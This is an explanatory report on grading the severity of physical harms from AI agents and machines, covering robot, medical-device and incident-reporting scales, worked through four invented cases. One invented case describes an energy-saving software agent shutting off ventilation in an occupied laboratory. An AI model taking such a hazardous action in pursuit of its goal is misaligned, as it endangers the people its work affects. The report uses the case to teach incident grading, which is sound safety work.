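# How to rate the severity of physical harms caused by AI agents

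## What does a severity rating record?

A severity rating is a word or number for how bad a harm is, such as "serious" or "4 out of 5". Engineers rate accidents that a machine might cause, device makers rate injuries that patients have already suffered, and editors of incident databases rate events that they often know only from the news. The UK's product safety regulator, OPSS, describes a range from effects a person can treat with first aid to long-term damage to health or death. A severity scale divides that range into a few grades and gives each grade an anchor, a description or example of what belongs there.

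An AI agent is an AI system that acts through a machine body or software, rather than only producing text for a person to read. Examples include a factory robot and a program that runs a building's heating. Machine safety, medicine and software security had scales for grading harm before such systems became common, and AI incident databases have since added their own. The scales are worded differently but share a few basic concepts.

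### Hazard, harm, severity and risk

The usual definitions of hazard, harm and risk come from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft safety standards. A hazard is a "potential source of harm". Harm includes injury to people's health and damage to property or the environment. Physical harm covers only the injury, illness or death of a person, so a robot that wrecks a lathe without hurting anyone has damaged property but done no physical harm. Severity is how bad a harm is, however likely it is. Risk combines severity with the probability that the harm occurs.

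In *Risk Assessment in Safety of Machinery*, Gauthier, Chinniah and colleagues (2018) gave 25 people with experience in machine safety a factory scenario that illustrates these distinctions well. A worker is changing the tool on a computer-controlled lathe while the robot that feeds the lathe stands by. The hazard is the robot's movement towards the worker. The hazardous situation is the worker standing in the robot's path, which happens for ten minutes, twice in each eight-hour shift. The hazardous event occurs when a controller fails, the robot receives a start command, and it hits the worker. The possible harm is multiple fractures, concussion or death.

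Only the last item affects severity. The ten-minute exposures, the quality of the controller and the worker's chance of getting out of the way affect probability. That chance is poor because the worker has turned away from the robot and is wearing hearing protection, and the end of the arm moves at about two metres a second. The probability is reduced by the robot's visual and audible warning and by its having no record of recent failures. The researchers' reference grades for this scenario, derived from the average result of 31 rating tools, are high for severity, mid-low for probability and high for risk.

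Suppose the factory installs a gate that cuts the robot's power whenever someone steps inside. The gate makes a blow less likely, which lowers the risk, but a blow would be just as severe if it happened. Slowing the arm down would reduce the severity.

A risk grade combines severity and probability, so readers can't work out the severity from the grade alone. Gauthier and colleagues print a typical risk matrix, a table with severity along one side and probability along the other. It assigns "moderate" both to a slight harm that is likely, such as a bruise, and to an extreme harm that is highly unlikely, such as a death.

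### Actual and potential severity

The same accident can end in several ways, so one event can warrant two grades: actual severity for the harm that occurred, and potential severity for the harm that could have occurred or still could. If a blow breaks a worker's arm but might have killed them, its actual severity is well below its potential severity.

Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, illustrate the difference with a self-driving car that fails to detect a red light when the sun is at a certain angle. If the car runs the light and injures a pedestrian, they record a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps clear at the last second, they record a near miss. If the junction is empty, they record a harm issue, because nobody was in imminent danger but the failure shows that harm could plausibly occur another day. The car's fault is the same in all three cases, so actual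 severity depends a good deal on luck, such as whether anyone is crossing the road. Rating potential severity removes some of that luck, but it requires the rater to judge an accident that did not happen.

The two grades can differ widely. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tested a set of criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. One of their ten test incidents was a database exposure on a platform for AI agents. On a five-level scale, they rated the harm that had occurred at 2 to 3 and the harm that could have followed, had someone exploited the flaw, at 4 to 5. That incident posed no risk of physical harm, but the distinction also matters for physical harm. A rating of 3 or 5 is of little use unless the record also states which of the two severities it refers to.

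The terms "incident" and "hazard" also have different meanings in different sources. The OECD paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) uses "AI incident" only for events that led to harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses "incident" both for events that caused harm and for those that could have. The OECD paper calls an event that could plausibly lead to harm, including a near miss, an "AI hazard", while ISO/IEC uses "hazard" for a source of harm. The ISO/IEC sense is more useful for grading because it separates what can hurt people from the event in which it does.

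### Three routes from an AI agent to a body

The simplest way for an AI agent to cause physical harm is through direct contact. In Arizona in 2018, a self-driving Uber struck and killed a pedestrian. Hoffmann and Frase attribute the collision to the car's AI model, which was poor at classifying jaywalkers as pedestrians and so recognised the person late.

An agent can also harm people indirectly, by changing the state of equipment they depend on, such as an infusion pump, a ventilator or an aircraft, so that it stops working safely. Hoffmann and Frase give the example of the two Boeing 737 Max crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. They list the crashes among the harms involving algorithmic systems.

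In the remaining route to harm, other people act on a decision or recommendation. In draft guidance on reporting serious incidents under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (2025) counts a malfunction as a cause if the harm would not have occurred as it did without the malfunction, and it accepts indirect causes. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's examples include a faulty analysis of a medical image that leads to the wrong treatment, and a system that wrongly classifies a patient as low risk, so that doctors miss a condition. Another law firm, Latham & Watkins, notes that the duty to report applies even if the harm occurs only after a clinician's own decision. A program that moves a patient down a waiting list is an agent in the sense given above, unlike one that only writes advice, and the harm occurs when staff work through the list.

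How a harm was caused should not change its severity grade. A fracture should get the same grade whether a robot arm or a misread X-ray led to it. But the cause does affect how easily a rater can see the harm. A collision causes immediate injury in one place, while a missed diagnosis may take months to cause harm, and the rater then has to separate the effects of the delay from what the disease would have done anyway.

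### Four invented cases

None of the following events happened. They are invented, so that the same four events can go through one scale after another.

1. **The lathe robot.** A robot that loads a lathe starts unexpectedly and breaks a worker's arm. The arm heals.
2. **The dosing system.** An AI system that controls a patient's medication gives an overdose. The patient has a seizure and recovers in hospital.
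3. **The driverless car.** A driverless car hits a pedestrian, who dies.
4. **The ventilation agent.** A software agent with instructions to save energy turns off the ventilation in an occupied laboratory. Staff notice before anyone comes to harm.

The robot and the car cause harm by contact, while the dosing system and the ventilation agent cause it through equipment. If the dosing system had only recommended the overdose and a nurse had given it, the seizure would have been just as severe.

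By actual severity, the death ranks highest and the laboratory incident lowest, since the staff were unharmed. The broken arm and the seizure are harder to rank. A fracture can mean weeks of pain and lost use of a limb, while a seizure may pass in minutes but can endanger life while it lasts. Raters may well disagree, and a scale based on permanent damage could order the two differently from one based on danger to life. The order of the list changes again when the incidents are rated by potential severity. The blow that broke the arm could have killed, and the stagnant air in the laboratory could have caused anything from a headache to several deaths, depending on what the staff were working with and how long they stayed.

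### What kind of number a grade is

Severity grades from 1 to 5 record which harms are worse, but not by how much. The psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, classified scales by how far their numbers can be changed without losing information. Severity grades form an ordinal scale. A 4 is worse than a 3, but the step from 3 to 4 need not equal the step from 1 to 2, and relabelling the five grades as 1, 2, 5, 20 and 100 would preserve everything they record. Temperature in degrees Celsius forms an interval scale, on which equal steps stand for equal differences but the zero is a convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the example that 60 °C is not twice as hot as 30 °C, which is clear in Fahrenheit, where the same temperatures are 140 and 86. The number of deaths forms a ratio scale, which has a true zero, so four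 deaths are twice as many as two. The type of scale determines which statistics make sense. Stevens allowed medians and percentiles for ordinal grades but held that a mean strictly requires at least an interval scale, and warned that the mean of ordinal grades is in error to the extent that the steps between them are unequal.

Stevens did not want to ban such averages altogether, and conceded that they had been useful in many cases. How much the error matters depends on what the grade is for.

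### Three uses, three demands

Wei and Heim list the policy goal as one of the seven dimensions of designing an incident reporting system. The goal matters just as much for a severity scale, because a rating that serves one purpose well can be nearly useless for another.

When severity ratings are used to choose safeguards before an accident, the rater grades potential severity and combines it with probability. Gauthier and colleagues describe the main purpose of risk estimation tools as ranking hazardous situations, so that a designer or a factory can identify the intolerable risks and decide where to act first. An incorrect estimate can lead to protective measures that are weaker or stronger than the danger requires. This use requires, above all, that the hazards under review be ranked in the right order. It matters much less whether "high" means the same thing at two plants, provided that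 each plant ranks its own machines correctly.

**Deciding which incidents to report or fix first.** For reporting, the rater mainly needs to decide whether a harm is serious. Under the EU's AI Act, an event is a serious incident if, among other things, it leads to a person's death or to serious harm to a person's health. The deadline is 10 days for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The driverless car clearly falls under the 10-day limit. Whether the broken arm and the seizure must be reported depends on whether they count as "serious", and Gomez and colleagues object that developers have no measurable threshold for this. Perset and Aranda, whose definition for the OECD uses nearly the same words, leave each jurisdiction to decide what is serious. Unlike an error between two grades well below this boundary,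 a small error at the boundary can determine whether the authorities hear of the event. The rater must also work fast, perhaps before anyone knows whether the patient with the seizure will recover.

Filtering by actual severity also excludes incidents that could warn of later harm. According to Gomez and colleagues, all four categories of serious incident in the AI Act require that harm has occurred, with a partial exception for fundamental rights. The ventilation agent's shutdown would therefore not be reported as harm to health. Yet the European Commission names early detection of risks as an aim of the reporting duty, and an agent that shuts off the air in an occupied room without injuring anyone is a very good early warning. Gomez and colleagues' own criteria include a separate test for near misses, which covers a narrowly averted incident if it reveals a failure that affects other systems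 or countries.

**Tracking trends.** In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) propose a 29-item form for reports from any country. They expect the OECD's incident monitor to show patterns of risk over time as reports accumulate. Severity is one of the form's seven mandatory items, while the numbers of deaths and injuries go in a separate, optional field. To track trends, a severity grade has to keep the same meaning from year to year and across groups of raters. If raters gradually become stricter, the share of "serious" events will rise even if the accidents are no worse.

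Differences in how incidents are collected can also distort a trend. Hoffmann and Frase compared two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository. Both show a steep rise in incidents, but their totals differ substantially, which Hoffmann and Frase attributed to different definitions of harm and different ways of gathering reports. Their annotators identified death more consistently than any other harm, which is a reason to keep a threshold count alongside the grades. A threshold count is the number of events at or above a fixed, observable level of harm, and the level chosen determines which events are counted. A count of deaths would include the driverless car and leave out the other three cases. A count of hospital admissions would add the dosing system and possibly the lathe robot. Neither count would include the ventilation agent.

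## How do robot safety standards grade injuries?

Machine designers estimate how severe an injury could be before any accident happens, and that grade helps determine how reliable the machine's safety controls must be. The two general standards for this work are ISO 12100, which covers assessing the risks of machinery, and ISO 13849-1, which covers the parts of a control system that protect people.

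A flow chart in Certifico's *10 steps to performance level* shows how ISO 12100 and ISO 13849-1 are used together. Under ISO 12100, the designer identifies the machine's hazards, then estimates and evaluates the risk from each. If a risk is too high, the designer tries to remove it by changing the design, then adds safeguards such as fences, and finally tells users about any remaining risk. ISO 12100 doesn't prescribe a rating tool, which helps explain why Gauthier and colleagues had 31 to compare. ISO 13849-1 applies when a safeguard depends on a control system, for example when a switch stops the robot if someone opens a gate. Engineers call this kind of protection a safety function.

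### Two grades and a risk graph

ISO 13849-1 has only two grades of severity, S1 and S2. Pilz's *Functional Safety and Risk Assessment* describes S1 as a slight, "normally reversible injury". It describes S2 as a serious, normally irreversible injury, including death, so a lost finger gets the same grade as a death.

The designer then makes two more choices. F1 stands for rare or short exposure to the hazard and F2 for frequent or long exposure. Wieland's *Safety Guidelines* (2018) defines P1 as a hazard that a person can avoid under specific conditions, and P2 as one that a person can barely avoid. A branching diagram called the risk graph leads from these choices to the required performance level of the safety function, from a (lowest) to e (highest):

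| Severity | Exposure | P1: avoidable under some conditions | P2: barely avoidable |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1, usually reversible | F1, rare or short | a | b |
| S1, usually reversible | F2, frequent or long | b | c |
| S2, usually irreversible, or death | F1, rare or short | c | d |
| S2, usually irreversible, or death | F2, frequent or long | d | e |

Each performance level stands for a range of failure rates. At level b, the safety function must have fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours of operation. At level d the limit is one per million hours, and at level e one per ten million.

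Changing the severity rating from S1 to S2 raises the required level by two steps on every branch, while changing exposure or avoidance raises it by one. Severity therefore counts as much as the other two factors combined, and a designer who misjudges severity will end up with controls that are far too weak or needlessly expensive.

The graph doesn't factor in how likely the hazardous event is. According to the trade journal PAPERmaking! (2017), it uses the worst case, a probability of 100%. A later edition of the standard introduced a parameter for this probability, but Wieland's guide omits it because the standard has no method for justifying a value. Instead of using the graph, designers can determine the level in another way or take it from a standard for their type of machine.

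### Three grades in the American method

The US robot industry has its own method, a technical report called RIA TR R15.306. An earlier version from 1999 had two grades, serious and slight. Roberta Nelson Shea, who has worked on the American robot safety standard since 1982, wrote in Plant Services' *Robotics safety gets an upgrade* (2016) that designers had become more comfortable with risk assessment and wanted finer distinctions, particularly for severity. The newer method has three grades:

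- **S1, minor:** first aid is enough.
- **S2, moderate:** the injury is normally reversible.
- **S3, serious:** the injury is normally irreversible.

Exposure is rated as prevented, low or high, and avoidance as likely, not likely or not possible. A matrix combines these two ratings with the severity rating to give one of five risk levels: negligible, low, medium, high or very high. The risk level determines the minimum protection. Severity strongly influences the risk level here too. In an example from Occupational Health & Safety's *A Simplified Method for Determining Residual Risk in RIA TR R15.306-2016*, the risk level for a minor injury stays low even when exposure is high and avoidance is not possible.

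Assessors apply the matrix twice, first as if the machine had no safeguards and then with them in place. A fence or light curtain changes the exposure rating but not the severity rating. To lower the severity rating, the designer has to eliminate the hazard or substitute a lesser one, for example by replacing a concentrated acid with a weaker one.

### Grading the broken arm

The lathe robot from the first case broke a worker's arm, and the arm healed. Suppose the working conditions matched Gauthier and colleagues' factory scenario, with two ten-minute exposures in an eight-hour shift.

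The worker is exposed for 20 minutes of a 480-minute shift, or one twenty-fourth of it. ISO 13849-1 allows F1 if exposure takes up no more than a twentieth of the operating time and happens no more than once every 15 minutes, so F1 is correct. The worker faces away from the robot and would have hardly any chance to escape, so the rating is P2. If the designer rates the injury as a fracture that heals, the severity is S1 and the required level is b. If the designer rates it as a possible death, the severity is S2 and the required level is d, which allows only a tenth as many dangerous failures.

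S2 is the right grade for designing the safety function, because the risk graph is based on potential severity and death is a possible outcome in Gauthier and colleagues' scenario. An investigator using the same two grades to record the actual severity of the same blow would correctly choose S1.

Actual injuries can also be hard to grade. ISO 13849-1 gives bruises and uncomplicated cuts as examples of S1, and amputation and death as examples of S2. A fracture lies somewhere between them. The word "normally" in the standard means the rater should consider the usual course of such an injury, and most simple forearm fractures heal well. But a fracture that runs into the elbow joint can leave the arm permanently stiff, and on the day of the accident the rater may not know which kind it is. The rater can find out by waiting until the arm has healed, but the grade then partly reflects the quality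 of the surgery and the worker's health. Experienced practitioners understandably disagree about how to grade machine injuries.

Under TR R15.306, the healed fracture is moderate (S2) because it needs more than first aid and is normally reversible. If the assessors treat two spells per shift as high exposure and consider escape unlikely, the full rating is S2, E2, A2. A potentially fatal blow would be S3. The extra grade is useful because it separates the fracture from a bruise, whereas ISO 13849-1 gives both the same grade. It doesn't make the stiff elbow easier to rate, because assessors must still decide whether the injury is reversible to choose between S2 and S3.

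The same label can also mean different things in different standards. "S2" means a reversible injury in the American method and an irreversible one in ISO 13849-1. If a company correctly logs the healed fracture as "S2" under the American method, a reader who assumes the log follows ISO 13849-1 will think the worker was permanently disabled or killed.

### Default levels in the 2025 standards

ISO published a new edition of ISO 10218, its standard for industrial robots, in February 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the complete installation, including the tool, the workpiece and the safeguards. The previous edition, from 2011, required performance level d for all safety functions. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, Part 2 now lists the individual safety functions and gives each a default level. For example, the emergency stop has level c,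 while the protective stop, which halts the robot when a safeguard detects someone, has level d. A designer can accept the default or justify a different level with a more comprehensive risk assessment.

The contents list of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) shows the same two routes. It puts the performance requirements in a normative annex, which is binding on anyone who claims to follow the standard, and an example of how to determine the required level in an informative annex, which is only guidance.

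A designer who accepts the defaults no longer has to grade an injury to decide how reliable a protective stop must be. The committee has already made that judgement, which should make designers' choices more consistent. But anyone studying injuries can learn less about a machine from the level, because a protective stop at level d could belong to a robot that might kill someone or to one that would leave a bruise. The designer still has to assess severity in the general risk assessment, which has its own chapter in Part 2.

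The United States adopted both parts of ISO 10218 in ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, published on 29 October 2025, and added a third part for companies that use robots. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) still offers TR R15.306 in packages with R15.06, so the three-grade method is available alongside the new default levels. In the EU, both parts of ISO 10218 became harmonised standards in September 2026, so manufacturers who follow them can presume that they meet the legal safety requirements the standards cover.

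### Limits on force and pressure

Injury grades are too coarse for robots that work next to people without a fence. These robots will sometimes touch someone, and almost every contact would be S1 at worst. The German occupational safety commission KAN (2014) therefore proposed two grades below S1. S0 would cover small bruises and swellings that heal without treatment, and H would cover harmless contact that causes no pain. KAN wanted the standards to draw these boundaries with measured forces and pressures, but of the 1,036 research papers that researchers evaluated for it, only 37 were relevant to the mechanical risks of such robots.

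The University of Mainz supplied much of the missing data in a study for DGUV, the German statutory accident insurance organisation. The researchers pressed a small plunger against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy people aged 18 to 66, steadily increasing the force until the person pressed a button to signal pain. DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body* reports large differences between people. At the chewing muscle, the median threshold was 15 newtons (N), about the weight of a 1.5 kg bag, but a tenth of the subjects felt pain at 9 N or less and another tenth only at 26 N or more. At the pad of the index finger, the median was 58 N. Men and metalworkers had higher thresholds, while age made little difference.

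ISO used the Mainz data in ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for collaborative robots, which share a workspace with people. It distinguishes quasi-static contact, in which the robot clamps a body part that can't move away, from transient contact, in which it strikes a body part that can. For each body region, it sets a pressure limit and a force limit for both kinds of contact. The pressure limit matters most for edges and small surfaces, and the force limit matters most for broad, blunt ones. The permissible force is either the force limit or the pressure limit multiplied by the contact area, whichever is smaller.

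Many of the limits in the 2016 specification were provisional estimates. To replace them, Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested volunteers with a clamping device and a pendulum. They also repeated the Mainz pressure measurements with a control group of 11 people. The table shows some of the limits they derived, with the Mainz pressure limits for comparison.

| Body location | Force limit, clamping (N) | Force limit, impact (N) | Pressure limit for clamping, Mainz (N/cm²) | Pressure limit for clamping, Behrens and Pliske (N/cm²) |
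|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 100 | 130 | 130 | 110 |
| Chewing muscle | 50 | 70 | 110 | 30 |
| Abdominal muscle | 60 | 80 | 140 | 40 |
| Forearm, radial bone | 110 | 190 | 180 | 80 |
| Palm, dominant hand | 190 | 480 | 260 | 70 |

The two pressure columns should agree because both cover the same kind of contact with the same plunger shape, but for the palm, the Mainz limit is nearly four times as high. Behrens and Pliske don't believe that the Mainz limits represent people's pain thresholds, and they recommend their own values for future standards. Their control group was small, but they point to a South Korean study with similar results. The two laboratories' force measurements were much closer than their pressure measurements, which suggests that the difference came from how they measured or analysed pressure, not from the volunteers.

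ISO has since moved most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066 into Part 2 of ISO 10218. The contact limits are in an informative annex, as they were in 2016, so they remain guidance. Nelson Shea (2025), in *Warning! Explicit Content*, expects ISO/TS 15066 to become a separate standard eventually.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) funded a study of the limits while ISO/TS 15066 was still a draft. The resulting 2012 report, *Collision and injury criteria when working with collaborative robots* (RR906), examined the evidence for the draft force limits, the methods for testing them, and whether the draft was likely to protect people adequately. According to Robinson's summary of the report in *Be on guard for cobot safety* (2023), the draft gave little weight to psychology, behaviour, the organisation of work, or the speed at which people themselves move. A worker who swings an arm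 towards the robot can make a collision worse even if the robot is slow.

RR906 also found that the criteria for acceptable collisions left out how often injuries happen. A force limit is the same whether a worker gets a painful knock once a year or once an hour. That is reasonable for rating severity, which is separate from frequency, but a factory also needs to know how often its workers will be hurt.

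### What pain reveals about injury

Pain usually starts well before injury. The Mainz researchers found only 16 small haematomas in 12,047 measurements, and DGUV concluded that the pain thresholds were a safe limit for clamping and compression at the tested places on healthy people. Behrens and Pliske found that volunteers felt pain at forces well below those that can cause severe injury. DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015) classes strains at the pain threshold as unpleasant events, not injuries.

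A team at the Fraunhofer institute where Behrens works considered the onset of pain too strict a criterion because of how it would limit force and pressure, according to Demaitre (2016) in *Fraunhofer IFF Robots Punch People for Research*. According to DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, assessors can use either the pain threshold or the onset of injury, meaning swelling or a minor haematoma, depending on the collision risk.

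The published limits are less cautious than the phrase "pain onset" suggests. Behrens and Pliske explain that ISO/TS 15066 sets each limit at the third quartile of the measured pain thresholds. About three in four of the people tested would therefore already feel pain at the limit. The results apply to healthy people, and DGUV warns against simply transferring them to people who are ill. Behrens and Pliske did not test the neck muscle because pressure on the nerves there could make a volunteer lose consciousness. They estimated its limits from those for the chewing muscle.

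Measurements above the limit don't show which injury is worse. A robot that broke a worker's forearm almost certainly exceeded 190 N, the impact limit for the radial bone, but a robot that left a painful bruise could have exceeded it too, and both contacts would fail the test. The limits are therefore useful for deciding whether a robot may touch people, but comparing a fracture with a skull injury requires a scale for actual injuries, such as the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS) used in trauma medicine.

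The new Part 1 of ISO 10218 uses physical limits to define a class of weak robots, called Class I. According to *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025), the moving parts of a Class I robot must weigh no more than 10 kg, with a top speed of at most 250 mm/s and a maximum force of at most 50 N. The robot's design must keep it within all three limits without relying on safety functions. Its safety functions then need only performance level b. All other industrial robots are in Class II, which generally requires level d. The lathe robot moves at about two metres a second, which is about eight times the Class I limit.

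Ferraro and colleagues trace the 50 N limit for Class I robots to the Mainz study and consider it below the pain-onset limits for every body area. Part 1 assumes a contact area of at least 0.5 cm², which makes the average pressure at most 100 N/cm², just under the lowest Mainz limit of 110 N/cm². A Class I robot is unlikely to break an arm, but contact below the Mainz limits could well hurt someone. At the chewing muscle, about nine in ten Mainz subjects felt pain by 26 N, roughly half the force a Class I robot may exert. A pressure of 100 N/cm² also exceeds the limits Behrens and Pliske recommend for 20 of 29 body locations.

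### Machines outside these standards

ISO 10218 applies to workplaces where the people near the robot are working adults and the public has no access or only restricted access. Part 1, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), excludes medical and healthcare robots, household products, service robots that the public can approach, and machines that lift or transport people. Of the four invented cases, the standard covers only the lathe robot. The driverless car operates among the public, and the ventilation agent has no robot arm.

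The standard's definition of an industrial robot includes an arm fixed to a mobile platform, but the standard doesn't cover hazards from the platform's own movement. For those hazards, ANSI lists the American standard R15.08 for industrial mobile robots and the international standard ISO 3691-4 for driverless industrial trucks.

A humanoid robot in a factory can meet the same definition, but because it balances on two legs, cutting its power can make it fall on someone, whereas cutting the power to a bolted-down arm makes the arm safer. ISO has begun drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. In Britain, HSE announced in June 2026 that it would work with the trade body Automate UK and the Manufacturing Technology Centre to produce its first joint guidance with industry on collaborative robots.

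The robot standards don't cover the dosing system either, in its case because it is a medical product. Its manufacturer has to grade the harm to a patient who may already be seriously ill, and the Mainz pain thresholds are least reliable for such patients.

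## How are harms from medical devices graded?

Before selling a medical device, a manufacturer grades the harm the device could cause. Once the device is in use, hospitals, regulators and the manufacturer grade the events that happen. The grading before sale follows ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, including software. A companion guide, ISO/TR 24971, explains how to apply the standard. India adopted the guide unchanged, as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Medical Devices* (2023).

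### From hazard to harm

The guide illustrates the path from hazard to harm with an electrical fault. The hazard is the 220-volt supply to an insulated wire inside a device. The insulation cracks (probability 0.01) and falls off the wire (0.1), a user switches the device on (0.1), and the user removes the cover (0.1). The user is now exposed to a live wire, which is the hazardous situation. The probability of this situation, P1, is the product of the four probabilities, or one in 100,000.

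P2 is the probability that the hazardous situation leads to harm. Each possible harm has its own P2: 0.1 for discomfort, 0.01 for a burn and 0.001 for death. Multiplying P1 by P2 gives the overall probability of each harm, which is one in a million for discomfort and one in 100 million for death. A designer using the ISO 13849-1 risk graph would give this hazard a single severity grade, S2, because it could kill. Under ISO 14971, the manufacturer can list all three harms, each with its own severity and probability.

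For the dosing system in the second case, the hazardous situation is a patient receiving too much of a drug. P1 covers the software's error and the failure of any check that should have caught it. P2 covers what the overdose does to the patient, which could be drowsiness, a seizure or death.

Some practitioners don't find this split useful. In Bills and O'Leary's *Probability of Occurrence* (2023), an online discussion among regulatory specialists, O'Leary calls it "pedagogical and not practical". ISO/TR 24971 makes the split optional. It helps when different experts have the relevant knowledge, as when engineers know how often a pump's checks fail and doctors know what an overdose does.

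The probability of a software failure is hard to estimate. Engineers can measure how often worn parts fail, but a programming error causes a failure whenever a particular combination of inputs occurs, and nobody may know how often that will happen. If the manufacturer can't estimate the probability of a harm, it should evaluate the risk on severity alone, according to the guide. The decision about an AI system that controls medication may then depend entirely on the severity grade.

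### Each manufacturer sets its own scale

Under ISO 14971, each manufacturer sets its own severity scale, including the number of grades and their definitions. It justifies the scale by the harms its device could cause and records it in the device's risk management file. The grades must describe how severe a harm is, not how likely it is, so "rarely fatal" would not be a valid grade.

ISO/TR 24971 gives two example scales. The shorter one has three grades: negligible (no injury or a slight one), moderate (a reversible or minor injury) and significant (death, or loss of function or structure). The longer one has five:

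| Grade | Anchor |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic or fatal | Death |
| Critical | Permanent impairment or irreversible injury |
| Serious or major | Injury or impairment that requires medical or surgical intervention |
| Minor | Temporary injury or impairment that doesn't require intervention |
| Negligible | Inconvenience or temporary discomfort |

An injury is "serious" rather than "minor" if it needs treatment. Raters can use medical records to judge this, because the records show what treatment a patient received. But doctors differ in how readily they treat, so the same injury could be rated "serious" at a cautious hospital and "minor" at another.

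A manufacturer that writes its own severity scale can fit it closely to its products. A company that makes wound dressings has to distinguish between different harms than a ventilator maker does. But two companies may mean different things by "critical".

Even within a company, different people have to grade harms consistently over many years, so the consultancy Johner Institute recommends defining grades by clear criteria, preferably with yes-or-no answers. It also points out that the manufacturer has to choose which harm in a chain to grade. For example, an overdose might cause a seizure, which leads to a fall and a broken hip that never heals properly. On the five-grade scale, the seizure is serious and the hip injury is critical but less likely, so the choice changes both severity and probability.

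### Software safety classes

Medical software also gets a safety class under IEC 62304, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The class determines how much of the standard's development process the manufacturer must follow. The Johner Institute's *Software Safety Classes (IEC 62304) versus Levels of Concern (FDA)* gives the definitions:

- **Class A:** the software can't contribute to a hazardous situation, or any resulting risk is acceptable once safeguards outside the software are taken into account.
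- **Class B:** the risk is unacceptable despite those safeguards, but the possible harm is not a serious injury.
- **Class C:** the risk is unacceptable despite those safeguards, and the possible harm is death or serious injury.

*Threat Assessment and Risk Analysis (TARA) for Interoperable Medical Devices* defines an injury as serious if it threatens life or needs medical intervention to prevent permanent harm. Pump software that can give a fatal overdose is therefore normally in class C. If the pump has a mechanical limiter that makes a dangerous dose practically impossible, the same software could be in class A. The class depends partly on the rest of the device, so an investigator can't use it to grade the harm a patient suffered.

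External safeguards have counted in this way since IEC's *Medical device software* (2015), an amendment that introduced a risk-based approach. When assigning a class, the manufacturer must still assume that the probability of software failure is 1.

A draft second edition would replace the three classes with two levels. NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) equates level I with class A and level II with classes B and C. Level II would therefore include both software that could cause a passing rash and software that could kill. A German standards committee is discussing whether manufacturers could keep some of the distinction between B and C within level II. In July 2026, the Johner Institute reported that the new edition might not appear until 2029, so the three classes remain in use.

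### US event reports and recalls

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts reports of harmful events into deaths, injuries and malfunctions. According to RegDesk, a regulatory information company, the FDA counts an injury as serious if it is life-threatening, causes permanent impairment or damage, or needs medical or surgical intervention to prevent such harm. A threat to life counts even if it is temporary, but cosmetic damage is considered trivial and does not count. *Threat Assessment and Risk Analysis* describes much the same threshold for a serious injury.

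Manufacturers must report a malfunction if it would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again, according to *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). Malfunction is therefore a category of potential severity rather than a grade for mild injuries, while death and injury are categories of actual severity.

The FDA also grades recalls, but a recall class describes a product rather than an event. FDA's *Recalls Background and Definitions* defines three classes. In Class I, there is a reasonable probability that the product will cause serious health consequences or death. In Class II, the product may cause temporary or medically reversible health consequences, or the probability of serious ones is remote. In Class III, the product is unlikely to cause any health consequences.

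These definitions mix severity and probability, as a risk matrix does. A skin patch that often causes a temporary rash and a pump that could kill but almost certainly won't can both be in Class II. But the FDA assesses severity and probability separately before it assigns the class. A copy of the rule published by Chan Robles lists the seriousness of the hazard, its likelihood, and the danger to groups such as children and surgical patients.

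### Hospital scales

Hospitals mostly grade what happened to a single patient. The World Health Organization (WHO) grades harm as none, mild, moderate, severe or death in its 2009 classification for patient safety. Mild harm needs little or no treatment. Moderate harm needs an intervention or a longer hospital stay, or is lasting. Severe harm needs a life-saving or other major intervention, shortens life expectancy, or is both major and lasting. The death grade applies if, on the balance of probabilities, the incident caused the death or brought it forward in the short term.

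For medication errors, many hospitals use an index from the US National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP). It has nine categories:

| Category | What happened |
|---|---|
| A | Circumstances that could cause an error |
| B | An error that didn't reach the patient |
| C | An error that reached the patient without causing harm |
| D | An error that required monitoring to confirm there was no harm, or intervention to prevent it |
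| E | Temporary harm that required intervention |
| F | Temporary harm that required a hospital stay or prolonged one |
| G | Permanent harm |
| H | Harm that required intervention to sustain life |
| I | Death |

Only categories E to I involve harm. Categories A to D make the index useful for near misses, which the WHO scale would group under "none".

Researchers also use the WHO grades to forecast harm from AI advice. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) had clinicians grade the potential harm of bad suggestions that an inexperienced doctor might make. They then gave the suggestions to 21 configurations of AI models along with real medical cases. On average, the models repeated 58% of the suggestions with potential for mild harm and 32% of those that could lead to death. When the researchers counted only suggestions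 that a model repeated in more than half of 20 runs, the figure for potentially fatal ones fell to 5%. These grades measure potential harm, so they can't be compared with a hospital's record of injured patients.

### Grading the seizure

Suppose the patient who received the overdose is at home. Paramedics stop the seizure with an injection, and the patient spends two nights in hospital and recovers fully. The table shows how the scales apply to this case.

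| Scale | Grade | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/TR 24971, three grades | Moderate | Lasting loss of function would make it significant |
| ISO/TR 24971, five grades | Serious | Permanent impairment would make it critical |
| IEC 62304, class of the software | C | External safeguards could lower it |
| FDA event report | Injury, if the seizure threatened life or the injection prevented permanent damage | Otherwise, probably malfunction |
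| FDA recall, class of the product | I or II | The probability of serious harm to other patients |
| WHO | Moderate | A life-saving intervention would make it severe |
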